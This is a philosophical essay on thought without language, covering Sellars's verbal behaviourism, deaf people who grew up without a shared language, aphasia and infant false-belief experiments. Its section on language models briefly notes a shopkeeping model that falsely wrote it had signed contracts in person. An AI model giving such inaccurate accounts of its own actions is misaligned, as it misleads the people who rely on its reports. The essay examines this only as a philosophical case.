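Sellars also describes a deliberately simple theory he calls verbal behaviourism. On this theory, thinking that it is raining is primarily saying "It is raining" candidly, without trying to achieve anything by it. In a secondary sense, it is having a short-term tendency to say so. When children learn to keep their thoughts to themselves, they acquire something like a switch that blocks this tendency. Sellars calls the theory "radically oversimplified" and uses it to show how far one can describe thinking without mentioning inner episodes.

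Taken literally, verbal behaviourism rules out thought in any being without a language, because such a being neither says anything nor has any tendency to. Deaf signers can still have thoughts, since Sellars allows that people can use language in gestures as well as in speech or writing. But babies would have no thoughts, and neither would Ildefonso before Schaller taught him, unless his earlier gestures already worked like a language.

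Jones's theory is more accommodating. Everyone in the story can speak, but the idea of a commentary suggests how to extend the concept of thought to someone who can't. Jones has already set aside the moving tongue and the sound. To apply the concept to a man who has never had a language, Jones would also have to set aside the tendency to speak. That would leave a state that is about something and that combines with hunger and other wants to produce intelligent behaviour. Attributing such a state to the man is reasonable to the extent that he behaves like people who guide themselves by words. If he looks over a net, finds the loose knot and reties it, he does what both women did.

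The evidence is nevertheless weaker in the man's case. Jones knew that the silent woman could talk, and had probably heard her talk her way through similar jobs. He has never heard the man do so, and must rely entirely on the resemblance between the man's behaviour and hers.

We also have less evidence of exactly what the man thinks. The woman could tell us whether she was thinking that the knot was loose or that the net would tear, but the man's behaviour may fit either description equally well. So we might be right to say that he had a thought about the knot but have no good reason to choose one English sentence over another to express it. The same is true of the sentence that Schaller supplied for the men who mimed the bullfight.

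Sellars was cautious about thought without language. In 1956 he remarked that Jones's theory is compatible with the idea that people acquire the ability to think in the process of learning to speak. The remark doesn't commit him to that idea, and his late paper *Mental Events* (1981) gave an account of how animals represent the world. According to lecture slides by the philosopher James O'Shea, Sellars distinguished "Aristotelian" systems of representation, which have explicit counterparts of words like "not" and "all", from "Humean" ones, which manage without them. A being with only a Humean system might represent a predator as nearby but be unable to represent that no predator is nearby.

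### Marras's objections and the dispute over behaviourism

Marras doubted that speech could serve as Sellars's model for thought. Rottschaefer (1983), in *Verbal behaviorism and theoretical mentalism*, summarises two of his objections, one of which is that, by Sellars's own method, meaning should be a theoretical notion. The point seems to be that Jones's neighbours observe only a man making certain sounds in certain circumstances. When they say the sounds mean that it is raining, they go beyond what they observe, just as Jones does when he posits thoughts. Speech would then have meaning only in a derivative sense, and could not be the independent model that Sellars needs.

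In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, which reprints much of his 1973 reply to Marras, Sellars argues that one could in principle describe all the rule-governed regularities that make up a language without using the word "means". We say "'Und' means 'and'" because this conveniently indicates the word's job, which would be very hard to spell out. If he is right, we can explain meaning without mentioning thoughts. But it doesn't follow that anyone can observe meaning, which Marras had questioned.

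Rottschaefer tries to supply the missing step by arguing that to say what an utterance means is, in the first instance, to explain it by its purpose, and that we can sometimes observe such purposes. Perhaps we hear a shout as a warning just as directly as we see an arm movement as reaching for a cup. This is plausible for the shout but less so for a remark about last year's weather.

If Marras is right, observers have to posit both the meanings of other people's words and their thoughts, and have no special reason to start with words. They could posit thoughts directly to explain intelligent silent behaviour, as Bennett did with the animal that cries when there is evidence of a predator. So the objection weakens Sellars's claim about the order of conceiving, but makes it easier to attribute thoughts to beings that never speak.

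Marras also objects that speech cannot be the model for all thought, because thought is primarily symbolic. Rottschaefer agrees that thought is primarily symbolic but believes that Sellars's theory can survive. The bullfight example shows why one might want a broader model, because a man charging about a room can represent a bull without using a sentence. But sentences still seem the better model for some thoughts, since it is hard to see how he could mime the thought that there was no bullfight, or that all bulls are dangerous.

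Fred Wilson published an article about Marras's criticisms in 1975, and Marras replied in *Sellars' behaviourism* (1976). As Tripodi's later analysis shows, whether Sellars was a behaviourist depends on which doctrine is meant. Sellars accepted that psychologists should take their evidence from behaviour, but he denied that our ordinary words for mental states can be translated into descriptions of behaviour, or that psychologists must define their own concepts that way. Jones has only behaviour as evidence when he posits thoughts, but he doesn't define them in terms of behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls the resulting theory "proto-functionalist" because it identifies thoughts by what they do.

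Tripodi nevertheless finds two behaviourist assumptions in the story. The first is that children learn words by reward. He rejects this because research suggests that even fourteen-month-olds need interconnected conceptual and social abilities to learn a simple word, but he thinks Sellars can do without the assumption, since a thought experiment only has to be logically possible. The second is that Dick learns to report his thoughts by being rewarded for correct reports, which Tripodi considers fatal to the argument. Even if he is right, this undermines only the account of how we know our own thoughts, because Tom was already attributing thoughts to Dick before Jones trained anyone to report them.

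### Language models and the three kinds of move

A language model makes many moves from words to words. It can go from "It's orange all over" to "It isn't blue", and explain that orange comes between red and yellow. Using "and" and "not" consists almost entirely of such moves. If a model draws the right conclusions with these words and reliably avoids contradictions, Sellars has little reason to deny that it uses them as we do. "Orange" is a harder case, because a system that handles only text never says the word on seeing something orange and never reaches for an orange pencil.

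*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies a distinction from Robert Brandom, Sellars's colleague at Pittsburgh, who explains meaning by the inferences that words enter into. "Hyper-inferentialism" holds that inferences from words to words are enough for meaning. "Strong inferentialism", which Brandom holds, also counts the circumstances in which speakers properly apply a word and the actions that follow. The paper concludes that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not the strong version, whereas models that also process images or sound could fit the strong one. Sellars requires all three kinds of move, so he would side with Brandom.

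In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about AI language systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. For example, two people could agree about everything a text-only model does and still disagree about whether its word "orange" means orange.

Models that accept images can make something like the move from perception to words, by producing "orange" when shown a picture of an orange pencil. Even a text-only model may make a few such moves, because Sellars includes responses to language itself, such as identifying an inscription as "2 + 2 = 4". Models that control other software can make something like the move from words to action, by producing "I will order more drinks" and then placing the order. The model relies on the software to act, but a person who raises a hand also relies on muscles.

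These moves have to form a dependable pattern. When the shopkeeping model wrote that it had signed contracts in person, the sentence fitted with other sentences about business deals, but no signing had prompted it. One such mistake proves little, but if a model's reports of its own past were generally unconnected to what had happened, it would have mastered only how those reports relate to other sentences.

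Some recent critics argue that even perfect performance would not be enough. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which draws more on Wittgenstein than on Sellars, distinguishes producing output that conforms to a pattern from following a rule. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* makes the same distinction and adds that real speakers take part in a practice in which others can assess and challenge what they say, and in which they can revise it.

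Sellars's pattern-governed behaviour falls between mere conformity and deliberate rule-following, and the training of language models resembles it in some ways. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely, which is somewhat like applauding a child. But being shaped into a pattern cannot be enough for thought, because Sellars also uses the analogy of bees, whose signalling natural selection has shaped in this way. He expects a full member of a linguistic community to be able to criticise other people's words and their own. A model can readily produce a criticism of its own answer. To find out whether this works as criticism, one would have to see whether the model gives up the faulty claim and whatever it had inferred from it, or just apologises and repeats the claim later.

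*Asymmetric Communication* also calls it a category mistake to treat understanding as an internal property of a system, since understanding is a status within a shared practice. Sellars would have some sympathy with this, because he too explains knowing a word's meaning as a practical ability. But he told the story of Jones partly to show that it is not a category mistake to speak of inner episodes. He could consistently hold that a model's grasp of a word depends on how the model uses the word, and that whether anything inside the model plays the role of the thoughts Jones posits is a separate question.

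Many models now write intermediate steps before they answer. According to verbal behaviourism, these steps would themselves be thinking, provided that the words had their normal functions and the model was candid. Jones would want to know whether the written steps produce the answer, or whether some inner process produces both. The model's statement that it "is thinking" cannot settle this. Dick's reports became trustworthy because Jones compared them with what Dick did, but a model can learn to write "I am thinking" from human text without anyone making that comparison.

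## Deaf people who grew up without a shared language

Sellars's Jones would have to judge what a man who had never had a language was thinking from his behaviour alone, but with some real people observers can check such judgements afterwards. In the nineteenth century many deaf children reached school at eleven or twelve with only the gestures they used at home. At school they learned to sign and write, and their teachers could then ask them what they used to think.

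Harvey Peet's *Notions of the Deaf and Dumb Before Instruction* (1855) reports how the three most advanced classes at the New York school he ran answered a series of questions in writing. He wanted to know whether people have an innate idea of God. His pupils seemed a good test because most had lived among Christians but had missed nearly everything people said about religion.

Peet begins by warning that deaf people's skill at imitation can mislead observers. Hearing people often see them "act precisely like those around them" and find it hard to believe that their motives and thoughts may be different. Some observers had concluded that God must have revealed himself privately to deaf people who appeared devout at worship.

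### What Peet's pupils remembered

Most of the pupils had no idea what the gathering at church was for, or could not remember having thought about it. One wrote that it was "as if a stone were in my head". Others had formed their own explanations. One had thought that the congregation came to worship the clergyman. Another had supposed that people went there to study various branches of knowledge, and that families at prayer were playing. One boy's mother had pointed to the sky and held up her hands when he refused to go, and he concluded that there was a Sabbath in heaven at the same time.

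These children sat and knelt in church with everybody else. That was poor evidence that they were thinking about God, because a child who was only copying the family would kneel just as reliably.

A deaf child could copy religious gestures and attach his own unorthodox beliefs to them. Jean Massieu, a deaf pupil of the abbé Sicard, recalled that as a child he had knelt morning and evening, joined his hands and moved his lips as his father had shown him. He was praying to the sky, which he wanted to come down at night, make his vegetables grow and cure the sick. When hail destroyed the crops, or his parents stayed ill, he threatened the sky with angry gestures. His kneeling also fitted his father's religion, so only the threats would have shown an observer that his beliefs were different.

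Peet also asked about God directly. Several pupils said they had had no idea of such a being. One had believed that somebody in the sky made thunder and lightning by turning a grindstone. Another had learned about God from his mother one winter Sunday, when she pointed to the stove, sat down in an armchair and pointed upwards. He took her to mean that God was made of iron and sat on a throne above the sky. A boy whose nurse had taught him in French about a being called "Dieu" told his father, while they were waiting for a steamboat on a very hot day, that Dieu was very cruel.

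The children had also drawn conclusions from patterns they noticed, and many of these conclusions were wrong. One boy saw that people who died had taken medicine, so he resolved never to take any. Others did not want to go to bed when they were ill, because they had noticed that sick people who stayed in bed generally died. An English boy found that he could make a strong wind with his mother's bellows, and decided that the wind that blew his cap off came from a gigantic pair somewhere. Another compared snow to flour and supposed that a mill in the sky ground it.

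These mistakes are good evidence of thought, because the children had generalised from what they saw and some of them acted on the result. A parent whose sick child refused to lie down could see that the child was afraid of something, but would probably have put the refusal down to stubbornness or pain. The parent could hardly have guessed that the child had formed a general belief about beds.

### How far to trust the answers

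Peet saw two problems with the answers. Some pupils' English was so imperfect that they probably said more than they meant, as when a girl wrote that she had believed the sun created the world. Others may have mixed their early ideas with what they had learned since.

The second problem is serious, because American schools for deaf children began religious lessons within months or even weeks of a pupil's arrival. Teachers saw the lessons as a rescue from ignorance, and some pupils wrote as though they had learned to see them that way too. One wrote that she had not understood God's goodness until "the dawn of education" beamed on her. Another used the same phrase when writing about the creation of the world. A pupil who had learned to describe her childhood as darkness might well report that she had no ideas then, even if she had had some.

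The odd answers are more believable than the conventional ones because pupils are unlikely to have learned them at school. No teacher in New York taught that God was made of iron. "I had no idea of God" is harder to interpret. A pupil who said this may have had no such idea, forgotten one, or learned that the one they had did not count as an idea of God.

Peet was nevertheless confident that thousands of deaf people in Europe and America had answered such questions, and that none had arrived unaided at the idea of a creator who governs the world. When a pupil had believed in a powerful being in the sky, he traced the belief to pictures or relatives' signs. Roch-Ambroise Bébian, a French teacher who knew deaf people and their signing very well, thought that most had some idea of a sovereign being before they went to school. Peet accepted this, but thought they had learned it from their friends.

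He was equally sceptical about Laura Bridgman, a deaf and blind girl whose teacher, Samuel Gridley Howe, claimed that she had discovered God by herself. Peet found in Howe's earlier reports that, two years before making the claim, Howe had written that Bridgman kept asking him about God, heaven and the soul, and that he was sure she had picked up the words from careless remarks. She had been talking with other blind girls every day for years.

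Peet's criticism of Howe is convincing, but Peet's own view is hard to test. He argues that anyone clever enough to infer a creator must have a well-developed language, whether of words or gestures, and that anyone with such a language in a Christian country will already have heard of God. If so, we could never find a deaf person there who had clearly reached the idea alone, even if some were capable of it. His evidence shows that churchgoing did not reveal what these children believed, but it is much weaker evidence about what they could have worked out.

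He didn't think gestures were a poor means of thinking. In his experience, the signing that developed wherever deaf people gathered could express anything words could. He also knew deaf people with hardly any written language whose minds were better developed than the average illiterate speaker's. He blamed his pupils' early ignorance on relatives who had been too dull, stiff or lazy to learn and develop the children's gestures with them.

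### The man of Chartres

An older story seems to confirm Peet's warning. In *Natural History*, Buffon repeats an account from the Paris Academy of Sciences for 1703 about a tradesman's son in Chartres who had been deaf from birth. At about 24, he astonished the town by suddenly speaking. He explained that he had begun to hear church bells three or four months earlier, that water had then run out of his left ear, and that he had since heard well with both ears. He had spent those months listening and quietly repeating words to himself.

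Theologians soon came to question him about God, the soul, and good and bad actions. His parents were Catholic, and he had gone to Mass and learned to cross himself and kneel as if in prayer. But he appeared never to have meant anything by these actions or understood what other people meant by them. He didn't even have a clear idea of death. The account concludes that he had led a purely animal life, though it adds that he was not short of natural intelligence and had lacked only the company of other minds.

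Peet does not discuss this story, but he gives a reason to be careful with it. He points out that a deaf person whose hearing returned would at first be like a baby who has not begun to talk, because speech takes years to learn. The man of Chartres had had only a few months. Perhaps he had been able to hear something all along. If he hadn't, the theologians were asking abstract questions of someone who barely knew French, and his failure to answer them is weak evidence of what he had thought before.

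The description of him as an animal is also hard to reconcile with his behaviour. He practised in private for months before he let anyone know he could speak. Someone who does that has noticed that other people use these sounds, wants to use them too, and expects to do it badly at first. The theologians had asked about the thoughts that interested them, and when they didn't find those, they seem to have assumed he had hardly any others.

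Imitation itself takes some thought. A man who kneels because he wants to do what his neighbours are doing has a thought about his neighbours, even if he has none about God. De Saint-Loup, in *A History of Misunderstandings*, observes that most deaf people, especially isolated ones, want to belong and use their gift for imitation to blend into the crowd. Everything seems normal until a hearing person tries to start a conversation. Medieval records show deaf people working in the fields, as craftsmen and as servants, so they could evidently learn complicated work by watching.

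### Ballard's question

Peet reported that hardly any of his pupils had ever wondered where the world came from, but Melville Ballard said that he had. Ballard became deaf as a baby and later taught at the national college for deaf students in Washington. Before he went to school, he communicated with his family in gestures, mostly about household matters. The American psychologist and philosopher William James quoted Ballard's recollections in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

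Ballard's father often took him along on business rides. On these rides, two or three years before he began to learn written language, Ballard started to ask himself how the world came into being. Once they passed a big old tree stump, and he wondered whether the first man had come out of it. Then he reflected that the stump was only the remains of a tree, which must have grown out of the ground like the young trees nearby, and he dismissed his idea about the first man as absurd. Much like Peet's pupils, he also imagined that thunder came from a great man in the sky.

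For James, this showed that thought does not need words. He believed that a deaf person could combine images of sight and touch into a system of thought as rational as a speaker's.

Wittgenstein was less sure what it showed. In section 342 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks whether Ballard is sure that he has correctly translated his wordless thoughts into words. He doesn't accuse Ballard of lying, and hesitates even to say that Ballard's memory has deceived him. He finds the recollections strange and does not know what one can conclude from them about Ballard's past. *Is it Possible to Doubt Everything?*, on the website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language, argues that we know what a thought about God or the origin of existence is when somebody puts it into words, but nobody can show us an example of one that isn't in words.

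Ballard supplied the sentence when he was a teacher, and we have no way to check it against what he had in mind as a boy. A translation can usually be checked against the original. As far as we know, his behaviour at the time doesn't help either, since he only sat beside his father and looked at a stump.

But some of his recollections are easier to accept than others. A boy could picture a man climbing out of a stump, and could remember that big trees start as small ones. If he then lost interest in the stump, "the first man did not come from there" would reasonably describe his conclusion. The general question about the world is harder to reconstruct, because it's hard to say what picture or gesture would represent a time when there was no world at all, rather than an empty field or a dark night. He may have felt puzzled about where many things came from, and only later found a sentence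 that seemed to cover them all.

Another answer that Peet collected gives James some support. A pupil at the school in Hartford, Connecticut, remembered seeing a large stone and asking a friend how it came to be there. The friend pointed to heaven, which the child did not understand. The reply suggests that the friend recognised the question as one about the stone's origin. We still have only the pupil's word that this happened. If it did, the child was wondering where something came from before having any words for it, which is close to what Ballard described.

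James may therefore have been right that Ballard was thinking on those rides, and Wittgenstein may have been right to doubt that Ballard's thoughts were exactly those he later wrote down. Ballard could also communicate using gestures, so his case doesn't show how much someone could think without any means of communication.

### Ildefonso

Susan Schaller's pupil Ildefonso had even fewer ways to communicate than Ballard, and was already an adult when she began teaching him. For weeks he only copied her signs, so she stopped addressing him and began to teach an imaginary student in an empty chair. She signed "cat", mimed stroking one, then moved to the chair and played the student who understands. By her account in *A Man Without Words*, Ildefonso suddenly realised that the sign named the animal. He began pointing at things around the room and demanding their names, and then he wept.

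He later became reluctant to discuss his life before language, so he left no recollections like Ballard's. We have to infer his earlier thoughts from his behaviour, mostly as one sympathetic witness described it. He had crossed a border, found work and lived to the age of 27, and he paid close attention to lessons whose purpose he couldn't have known. That is hard to explain unless he had many beliefs about people and places. But until the lesson with the cat, he apparently did not realise that things have names. He had watched people talk all his life, and his behaviour among them gave little sign that he didn't understand what they were doing.

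### False belief in Nicaragua

Experimenters can avoid the weaknesses of testimony from memory by testing people who still have no shared language, and many have done so in Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people there lived apart from one another and used home sign with their families. Then new schools in Managua brought deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them Spanish, but the children pooled their gestures and began to create a language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Children who arrived in the 1980s learned it from older pupils and made it richer. Nicaragua therefore has adults of similar background who grew up with almost no shared language, an early and limited version of one, or a much fuller version.

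Ann Senghas and another psychologist, Jennie Pyers, compared the two groups of signers in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), using picture stories like the one about the boy whose brother moves his train. Participants looked at the pictures and chose which of two endings completed the story, so they did not have to follow a spoken question. The researchers also showed them short films about people making mistakes and noted how often they used signs for mental states, such as knowing and thinking, when describing what had happened.

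The older signers, adults in their twenties, used few of these signs and generally failed the test. The younger ones, many still in their teens, used more of them and did better on the test. If people learned about false belief just by watching others for long enough, the older group should have done better, since they had been watching for longer. About two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states and had also improved on the false-belief test.

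Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning a language contributes something that social experience doesn't. But the groups were small, and people generally learn signs for thinking by talking with others about what somebody thought, so the conversations may have mattered more than the vocabulary.

In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017), Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola compared Nicaraguan home signers, deaf adults who had never learned a shared language, with signers of an early version of Nicaraguan Sign Language and with hearing Spanish speakers who had had little schooling. They began with tasks that do not involve belief. In one, the participant had to judge what someone sitting opposite could see, or whether a picture looked upside down to that person. In another, somebody photographed a scene and then changed the scene, and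 the participant had to work out what the photograph would show.

The home signers did as well as the other groups on these tasks. The photograph is a useful comparison because, like a false belief, it represents the world as it used to be. Someone who understands the photograph can already distinguish how things are from how they are represented. Yet the home signers failed when they had to predict what a person with an outdated belief would do.

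Gagne and Coppola infer that home signers' difficulty did not come from a general inability to think about representations, at least visual ones. They suggest that home signers may lack a linguistic form of this ability, but note that nobody can test this with the gestures they have.

Some of the early signers failed too, and so did some of the Spanish speakers, even though they were hearing adults with a full language and verbs for thinking and believing. The Spanish speakers' failures make the home signers' results harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that how often people talk about mental states may matter as well as whether they have the words, and they mention schooling and children's play as other possible influences. A Nicaraguan adult who fails a picture test may still have realised that a neighbour can be mistaken. Unfamiliarity with tests could explain some failures among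 the home signers as well as the Spanish speakers, but the home signers did worse, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Studies of deaf children elsewhere support the same conclusion. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews research on deaf children who were born to hearing parents, saw no sign language and learned to speak years late. They were also late to understand false belief, even on tests that used as little language as possible. The children who did better had larger vocabularies and understood sentences that report what somebody thinks or says, such as "She said that the dog was outside", which can be true even if the dog was inside. The paper argues that language therefore helps children develop the reasoning itself, not just understand the experimenter. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because children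 who are exposed to more language also learn more about other people from it.

Taking the words out of a test does not always make it easier. Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, tested 30 hearing and deaf children aged four to eight. The deaf children, who had cochlear implants, did better than chance when they heard a story and answered a question about it, but not on two versions without words. If the researchers had used only the wordless versions, they would have underestimated the deaf children's understanding of false beliefs.

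Tests that rely on words can mislead as well. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) examines a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones at understanding sarcasm, double bluffs and beliefs about beliefs. The reviewers point out that the groups also differed on the control questions, which check whether a participant has followed the story. The analysis included people who got these wrong. The test was also probably written, so it may partly have measured reading ability.

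### Counting without number words

The way a person uses money can suggest an ability without proving it. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues, including Coppola, studied four adult home signers for *Number without a language model* (2011). All four had jobs, earned money and spent time with hearing friends and relatives. Someone who saw them buying food would probably have assumed that they could count.

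The researchers had the participants describe short stories in which the number of things mattered, and watched how many fingers they held up. They also gave the participants tasks that needed no communication about number. A participant might see a row of objects and have to lay out a row with the same number, or feel the experimenter knock on his fist several times and have to knock back the same number of times.

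The home signers were reliable with one, two or three items. With more than three, they were often slightly wrong, holding up too many or too few fingers. Hearing Nicaraguans without schooling and deaf people who had learned a conventional sign language did not have this difficulty.

The home signers clearly had thoughts about quantity. When they used their fingers to tell others how many things there were, they held up more fingers for larger groups, so they weren't guessing. But their behaviour doesn't support the claim that they thought there were exactly seven things. "About seven" describes their thought better, though still imperfectly, because they had no equivalent of the word "seven". Their success with money doesn't show that they had exact number thoughts, since people can recognise notes by colour or design, remember what things normally cost, and rely on a shopkeeper for the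 rest.

In *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults* (2011), Molly Flaherty and Senghas gave 30 deaf and 10 hearing people eleven tasks that involved matching or counting. All the participants lived in a society full of prices and dates, but the deaf participants varied in how well they could count. Only those who had memorised a sequence of number signs could keep track of exact quantities. An unconventional sequence worked as well as a standard one, and some people had learned theirs as adults.

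This makes it less likely that the home signers had a general intellectual weakness. They lacked a particular tool that their hearing neighbours had learned by rote as children and probably didn't remember learning.

### Adults who lose their grammar

None of this shows whether people need language while they think or only to learn how to think certain things. Studying adults with severe aphasia helps to distinguish these possibilities. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with agrammatic aphasia may still know many words but be unable to form a sentence or understand one whose meaning depends on word order. For example, they cannot reliably tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion".

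Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man in this condition in a 2000 paper on causal reasoning and grammar. He could no longer construct or follow sentences that report beliefs, but he passed false-belief tests, which the experimenters explained in very simple language, and could work out the likely causes of events. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley and colleagues reported on three men who had lost their grammar but could still calculate. They knew that swapping the numbers in a subtraction changes the answer, and they could do sums with brackets, although both depend on order and structure much as sentences do.

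So an adult can reason about beliefs and exact numbers without being able to express this reasoning in sentences. If we judged these men by their speech, as Descartes might have done, we would badly underestimate them.

The men had all spoken normally for decades before they became ill, which limits what we can infer about home signers from their cases. They had learned to count with number words and had heard countless remarks about what people think. They may have developed through language the abilities they kept after losing it, which would fit the Nicaraguan findings. They may also still have used single words, or remnants of grammar that the tests did not detect, to guide their thinking.

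The aphasic men and the home signers both lacked usable sentences. We can say that an aphasic man believes there are exactly seven coins, because he passes tests that only someone with exact numbers would pass. We don't have the evidence to say the same of a home signer, even though he may be better at shopping.

The families of Massieu, Ballard and the home signers were right to treat them as people with thoughts. A boy who refuses medicine because he has seen patients die, or a man who holds up roughly the right number of fingers, is not merely copying anyone. But hearing people were wrong to assume that a deaf person who behaved like them must be having the same thoughts. They could have learned more from times when he behaved differently, such as when Massieu got up from his prayers and threatened the sky.

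## Infants tested before they can speak

Harvey Peet could ask his pupils what they used to think, because they remembered their lives before school. But hardly any adult remembers being fifteen months old, so psychologists have to test infants directly. Babies can't answer questions and are clumsy with their hands, but they look at things and look away when they lose interest.

### How a look becomes evidence

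In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant watches a scene several times and gets used to it. The experimenter then shows one of two endings and measures how long the infant looks before turning away. As *Longer looking to agent with false belief* explains, one ending should surprise an infant who has a certain expectation, and the other should not. If infants look longer at the supposedly surprising ending, the experimenter infers that they had the expectation. A single long look proves little, because the infant may be interested in something irrelevant, such as the actor's hair, so researchers compare group averages.

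In 1987 the psychologist Renée Baillargeon used the method to test whether infants of about four months expect hidden objects to go on existing. She first let the infants get used to a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge. She then put a box in its path. The screen hid the box as it rose, then either stopped where the box was or swung all the way down as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the full swing. They had already seen that movement many times, so they were not looking longer just because it was new.

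However, infants sometimes prefer to look at what they already know. An infant who had not yet tired of the full swing might look longer at it for that reason, without expecting anything about the box. When the *ManyBabies 5* team planned a large study of these preferences, they wrote that researchers poorly understand what determines them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* and concluded that infants respond both to what looks new and to what is conceptually new. So a long look may reflect some understanding of the scene, but only if the experimenter has made sure that neither ending looks newer than the other.

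### An actor, a toy and two boxes

Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon applied the method to beliefs in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005). They tested 56 infants, who sat facing a stage with a green box and a yellow box on it. An actor stood behind the boxes.

In the first of three familiarisation trials, the actor played with a toy slice of watermelon and hid it in the green box. In the second and third, she reached into the green box and kept her hand there. In the next trial, the toy either stayed where it was or slid from one box to the other, and the actor either saw this happen or missed some of it. In the test trial, each infant saw her reach into only one of the boxes and keep still while the experimenters timed how long the infant looked.

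| What the actor saw | Where the toy ended up | Reach that infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|
| The toy stayed in the green box | Green box | Yellow box |
| The toy moved to the yellow box | Yellow box | Green box |
| The toy in the green box, but not its move to the yellow one | Yellow box | Yellow box |
| The toy's move to the yellow box, but not its return to the green one | Green box | Green box |

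In the last two cases, infants looked longer when the actor reached into the box that really held the toy. An infant who went only by its own knowledge should not have been surprised by this. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected the actor to act on her belief, even when it was false.

This was surprising because children usually pass the spoken false-belief test only at about four. According to *Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words*, those of three and under reliably fail it. They may fail because the spoken test makes too many other demands on them. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Young Toddlers Can Tell When Others Hold False Beliefs*, children of two and a half could answer spoken false-belief questions once the experimenters had made the task easier. But these children were still more than a year older than Onishi and Baillargeon's infants.

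### Attempts to repeat the findings

Other researchers measured where children look before an event, since people tend to look at a door when they expect someone to come out of it. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked towards the place where an actor would wrongly expect to find an object. Many similar reports followed, including some on apes.

Later attempts often failed. A manuscript in the psychologist Lucie Zimmer's doctoral dissertation describes a survey of 65 published and unpublished attempts. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes, whichever method the researchers used. Two laboratories, working with some of the original researchers, also repeated Southgate's experiment directly. They concluded in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) that the procedure does not reliably get children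 to predict actions at all. If a child does not look ahead even when the actor has no false belief, we cannot learn anything about the child's understanding of beliefs from where the child looks in the false-belief trial. This failure therefore removes a piece of evidence for early understanding but is not evidence against it.

Supporters and critics of the early findings then collaborated on a project called ManyBabies 2. They began with a simpler question than false belief, whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Forty-seven laboratories took part.

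The participants watched a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows and is out of sight in the tunnel for four seconds, during which the researchers recorded which exit the participants looked at. In four familiarisation trials the bear always came out on the mouse's side, and both toddlers and adults tended to look there before it appeared.

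In the test trials, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched all this or went away and came back only after the mouse had settled in the second box. Viewers who keep track of what the bear knows should look towards the mouse's exit more when the bear has watched. Adults did so, giving that exit an estimated 58 per cent or so of their looking when the bear knew where the mouse was and about 38 per cent when it didn't. The difference went the other way for toddlers, with estimates of about 56 and 66 per cent.

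The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which works like the likelihood ratio. The toddlers' looking was 21 times more probable if the bear's knowledge affected where they looked than if it did not. This does not support the original prediction, because the difference was in the opposite direction. It also doesn't fit the simplest deflationary explanation, that toddlers just look towards the hidden mouse, because they would then have looked there equally in both cases.

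Zimmer suspects the films contributed to the negative result. Their timing differed, the bear's movements may have been confusing, and the bear may have distracted toddlers by remaining visible when it was supposed to be away. Toddlers also switched their gaze between the bear and the mouse less than adults did, so some may not have noticed what the bear could see. But how often toddlers switched did not predict which exit they looked at. Before collecting the data, the researchers said a negative result would not show that toddlers lack the ability, because simpler versions of the task were possible.

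The results were still under review in 2025, and in February 2026 a university repository listed them as not refereed. Despite the project's origins, the results do not include a test of false belief. Zimmer says the next step is to run one with adults, and that running it with young children would not be meaningful until the researchers understand what happened with the toddlers.

### Beliefs, rules or novelty

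Even if Onishi and Baillargeon's results could be replicated reliably, it would still be unclear how to interpret them. Infants may represent the actor's belief. They may instead use a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". Or they may look longer at whatever is new to them or has caught their attention, without any expectation about what the actor will do.

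The simplest version of the novelty explanation fails. The actor had only ever put her hand in the green box, so a reach into the yellow box was always newer to the infants, but they looked longer at the green reach in two of the four cases. A subtler version is harder to exclude. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* explores the idea that infants pick up other people's interest in things. They might pay more attention to a toy's move if the actor is watching it, and so remember better where the toy was when she last saw it. A reach into the other box would then conflict with the infant's own strongest memory. Both this idea and the rule that people look where they last saw things predict every row of the table.

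Infants might also think the actor doesn't know where the object is, rather than that she has a false belief about it, and expect ignorant people to make mistakes. With two boxes, the only possible mistake is to reach into the empty one, which she would also do if she had a false belief. A third box would distinguish the two explanations. Infants who only expected a mistake should not be surprised by a reach into either empty box, while infants who represented her false belief should expect her to reach into the one where she believes the object is.

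Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, found another way to test whether infants attribute beliefs or only expect people to look where they last saw an object. One woman put a ball in a box and left, and a second woman moved it to a cup. When the first came back, the second told her, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants then looked longer if the first woman reached for the box, although she had last seen the ball there. They did not react this way when the second woman said only "The ball and the cup!", so hearing the two objects named was not enough. One could add a rule that people look where someone has told them to, but, as with Bennett's example of the alarm cry, a single belief about where the ball is would cover both cases. The experiment also shows that infants of this age understand some language, even though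 they can hardly speak, so they are not an example of thought in the complete absence of language.

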